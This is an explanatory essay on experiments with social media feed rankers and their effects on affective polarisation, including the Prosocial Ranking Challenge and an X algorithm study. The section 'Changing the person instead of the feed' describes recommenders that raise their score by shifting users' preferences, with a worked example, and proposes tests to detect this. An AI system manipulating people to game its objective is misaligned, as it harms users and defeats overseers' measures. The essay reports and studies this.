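In a later, longer experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The table gives the significant effects in standard deviations.

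| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
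| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average Democrats and average Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added relevant news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 2-degree shift on X, which was in warmth towards the other party only. Stray and colleagues equate their effect to two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would feel to any one person, although a platform could apply the same change to everybody.

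The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would have been a 40% chance of finding at least one effect at the usual 5% threshold. The average effect on polarisation only just passes that threshold, so it would be weak evidence by itself. It is more credible because the effects of all five rankers were in the same direction and earlier experiments had found effects of similar size. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and even the one that added news didn't make people better informed.

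Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Ranking by engagement therefore doesn't necessarily maximise the time people spend on a platform. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News also had one of the two largest effects on polarisation, but the ranker that combined promotion with demotion reduced polarisation about as much without significantly worsening users' reported experience.

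Stray and colleagues point out that users generally take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. They argue that a six-month experiment therefore probably captured a stable effect, which would continue for as long as the ranker ran. This argument is reasonable for a feed that stays changed, but it doesn't show whether people would keep their warmer feelings after the old ranking returned. The rankers also didn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, so changing everything a person sees could have a larger effect.

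### Better values or fewer insults

These rankers store different things, but most also give hostile posts less space. The benefit might come from the new value score or simply from the reduction in hostile posts.

In the experiment on X, the score measured hostility, so the two explanations coincide. The researchers moved posts down instead of deleting them, partly because of possible concerns about censorship, as one of them told Northeastern University. But people saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group, so the effect was close to removal. An earlier paper, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), compared the two methods directly. Relative to an engagement-based feed, moving posts down lowered partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them lowered it by 0.20, so the choice between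 the two seems to matter little for animosity. Leaving the posts in place with a warning attached backfired among conservatives.

In the ranking challenge, promoting constructive posts had no significant effect alone but did when combined with demoting toxic ones. The difference between the two rankers was not itself significant, so the data are compatible with both having the same effect and do not show that demotion was responsible. Add News also reduced polarisation without identifying hostile posts.

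When a recommendation system adds compassionate posts to a feed, it pushes other posts down, and some of those will be hostile. Scoring posts for compassion can therefore reduce hostility in the feed without measuring it. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers could randomly assign people to four feeds: the usual one, one with hostile posts replaced by recipes and sports results, one with recipes and sports results replaced by compassionate posts, and one with both replacements. The second feed would show the effect of removing hostility, and the third would show the effect of adding compassionate posts.

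Some of the benefit may come from ignoring engagement. Milli and colleagues found in their audit that engagement ranking amplified hostility on Twitter. Researchers led by William Brady then compared three feeds on the social network Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content and made users worse at perceiving social norms. It performed worse than both a chronological feed and a ranker designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed also made users believe politics was more polarised. A chronological feed contains no value score, so a platform may be able to get part of the improvement without choosing values to promote.

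The case for showing fewer hostile posts is therefore stronger than the case for promoting good ones. In these experiments, the researchers also chose the scores to benefit society. Users could decide what to promote only in the separate work on feeds ranked by chosen values. Not having that choice may be one reason some participants in the ranking challenge liked their new feeds less.

### Finding the fault in a feed

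An engineer who finds too much hostility in a feed can first change the weights on the existing signals. If that alone moves the angry posts down, as it did in the earlier example, the stored predictions were good enough and the company's weights were the problem.

If two posts have identical predictions, no choice of weights can rank one above the other. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds in general, reducing the weight on engagement would show users less politics of every kind, and a platform that wanted to reduce only hostile politics would need a new score to identify it. Other studies find that toxic posts attract more engagement, so an engineer should check this on the platform's own data. If posts that users judge very differently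 keep receiving nearly the same predictions, the problem is in the stored form.

A weak model can produce the same symptom, for example when it has too few survey answers to learn from. Comparing its predictions with answers held back from training would reveal this weakness. In that case, more data or a better model might help, without the need for a new kind of information.

If the predictions are accurate and better weights are available, the remaining explanation is that the company prefers the current feed. It may want to avoid losing engagement, but people spent extra time on X in the ranking challenge, so nobody should assume a loss without testing for it.

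### Changing the person instead of the feed

The feeds in these experiments changed how people felt about politics. This is a problem for any system scored on people's reactions, because the system can raise its score by changing what people want as well as by giving them what they already want. Micah Carroll and co-authors studied this problem in 2024 in terms of reward functions that change and can be influenced.

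Suppose a user opens her feed twice, and each time the recommender shows her either friends' news or political arguments. At first, friends' news is worth 6 to her and arguments are worth 2. If she sees arguments on the first visit, she acquires a taste for them, and by the second visit arguments are worth 12 to her and friends' news only 1. If she sees friends' news first, her preferences stay the same.

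| Shown on both visits | By her earlier preferences | By her preferences at each visit | By her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' news | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Arguments | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

Friends' news is clearly better by her earlier preferences, but arguments are better by the preferences she would have after the change. A system that adds up her satisfaction at each visit also chooses arguments, which total 14 against 12 for friends' news. Arguments satisfy her poorly on the first visit but make her easier to satisfy on the second.

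A system that considered only the next visit would show friends' news, since 6 is more than 2, and would then do the same again. In this example, looking less far ahead removes the reason to change her. But such a system could still change her by accident if the arguments happened to score higher on the first visit. It would also never show her something she needs time to appreciate.

If the arguments were chemistry tutorials that bored her at first and fascinated her later, all the numbers could stay the same, but many people would call the change an improvement. The difference is whether she endorses the change, which none of the three columns records. A developer should ask her beforehand as well as afterwards, because her later answer may be a product of the change. She might say that she would like to enjoy chemistry but would hate to become someone who enjoys arguing with strangers.

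Comparing 14 with 12 also assumes that one unit of value means the same before and after the change. Her choices on each visit can't establish this, for the same reason that comparisons can't put two people's scores on a common scale. Platforms avoid the question when they count minutes, which have a fixed length, but a system that maximises minutes will favour any change that makes her watch longer.

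### Evidence from real users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, provide some of the best evidence of lasting shifts outside simulation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. The main sample contained 4,965 people, about a quarter of whom had already been using the chronological feed.

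Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party identification and affective polarisation did not change. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

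The asymmetry may arise because people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and those newly exposed to it began to follow such accounts. If these users saw their feeds in chronological order, the share of posts by conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched.

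A follow is one of the clearest preferences a platform stores. In this experiment, the algorithm helped produce some of the follows, but they look the same in the record as follows of accounts that users found on their own. A later system that learns from the follow list will treat both kinds as the user's own choice.

The asymmetry could instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users, for instance in how much control they want. The researchers could adjust only for traits they had measured. The group that started with the chronological feed also had only about 1,200 people. Although the algorithm changed people's views, the experiment did not test whether the ranker favoured certain posts *because* they changed people in ways that raised its score.

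For that to happen, the change in a person would have to affect the signals the system learns from. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising content, so attitudes do seem to influence engagement. Together with the results from X, this makes a feedback loop plausible, but the evidence for each half of the loop comes from different experiments. The recommender that Gorman and Armstrong simulated did learn to exploit its users' weaknesses, but the researchers had written the rules for how those users behaved.

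Other experiments found little change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) compared slanted video recommendations with balanced ones in three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage. Because the exposure was short, slower effects remain possible. A large study during the 2020 election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that their result helps explain this, because turning an algorithm off leaves its earlier influence in place. They acknowledge that platforms differ, and nobody can repeat the 2020 study on people who had never used the algorithm.

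To test for the problem, a platform could first ask users what they want from their feeds and which changes in themselves they would welcome. It would then train two rankers on the same data, one scored on the next session and the other on the next three months. If the second ranker moved users further than the first did in directions they had said they didn't want, while raising its own score, the likely fault would be scoring it on preferences it can influence.

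A more capable ranker might also change people more because it is better at finding new interests for them. In that case, most of the changes should be ones they had said they would welcome. If the company had given certain posts extra weight for commercial or political reasons, views should shift in the same direction under both rankers, since both would promote those posts. The platform would also need a control group with an unchanged feed, because people's views change during an election campaign regardless of what a recommender shows them.
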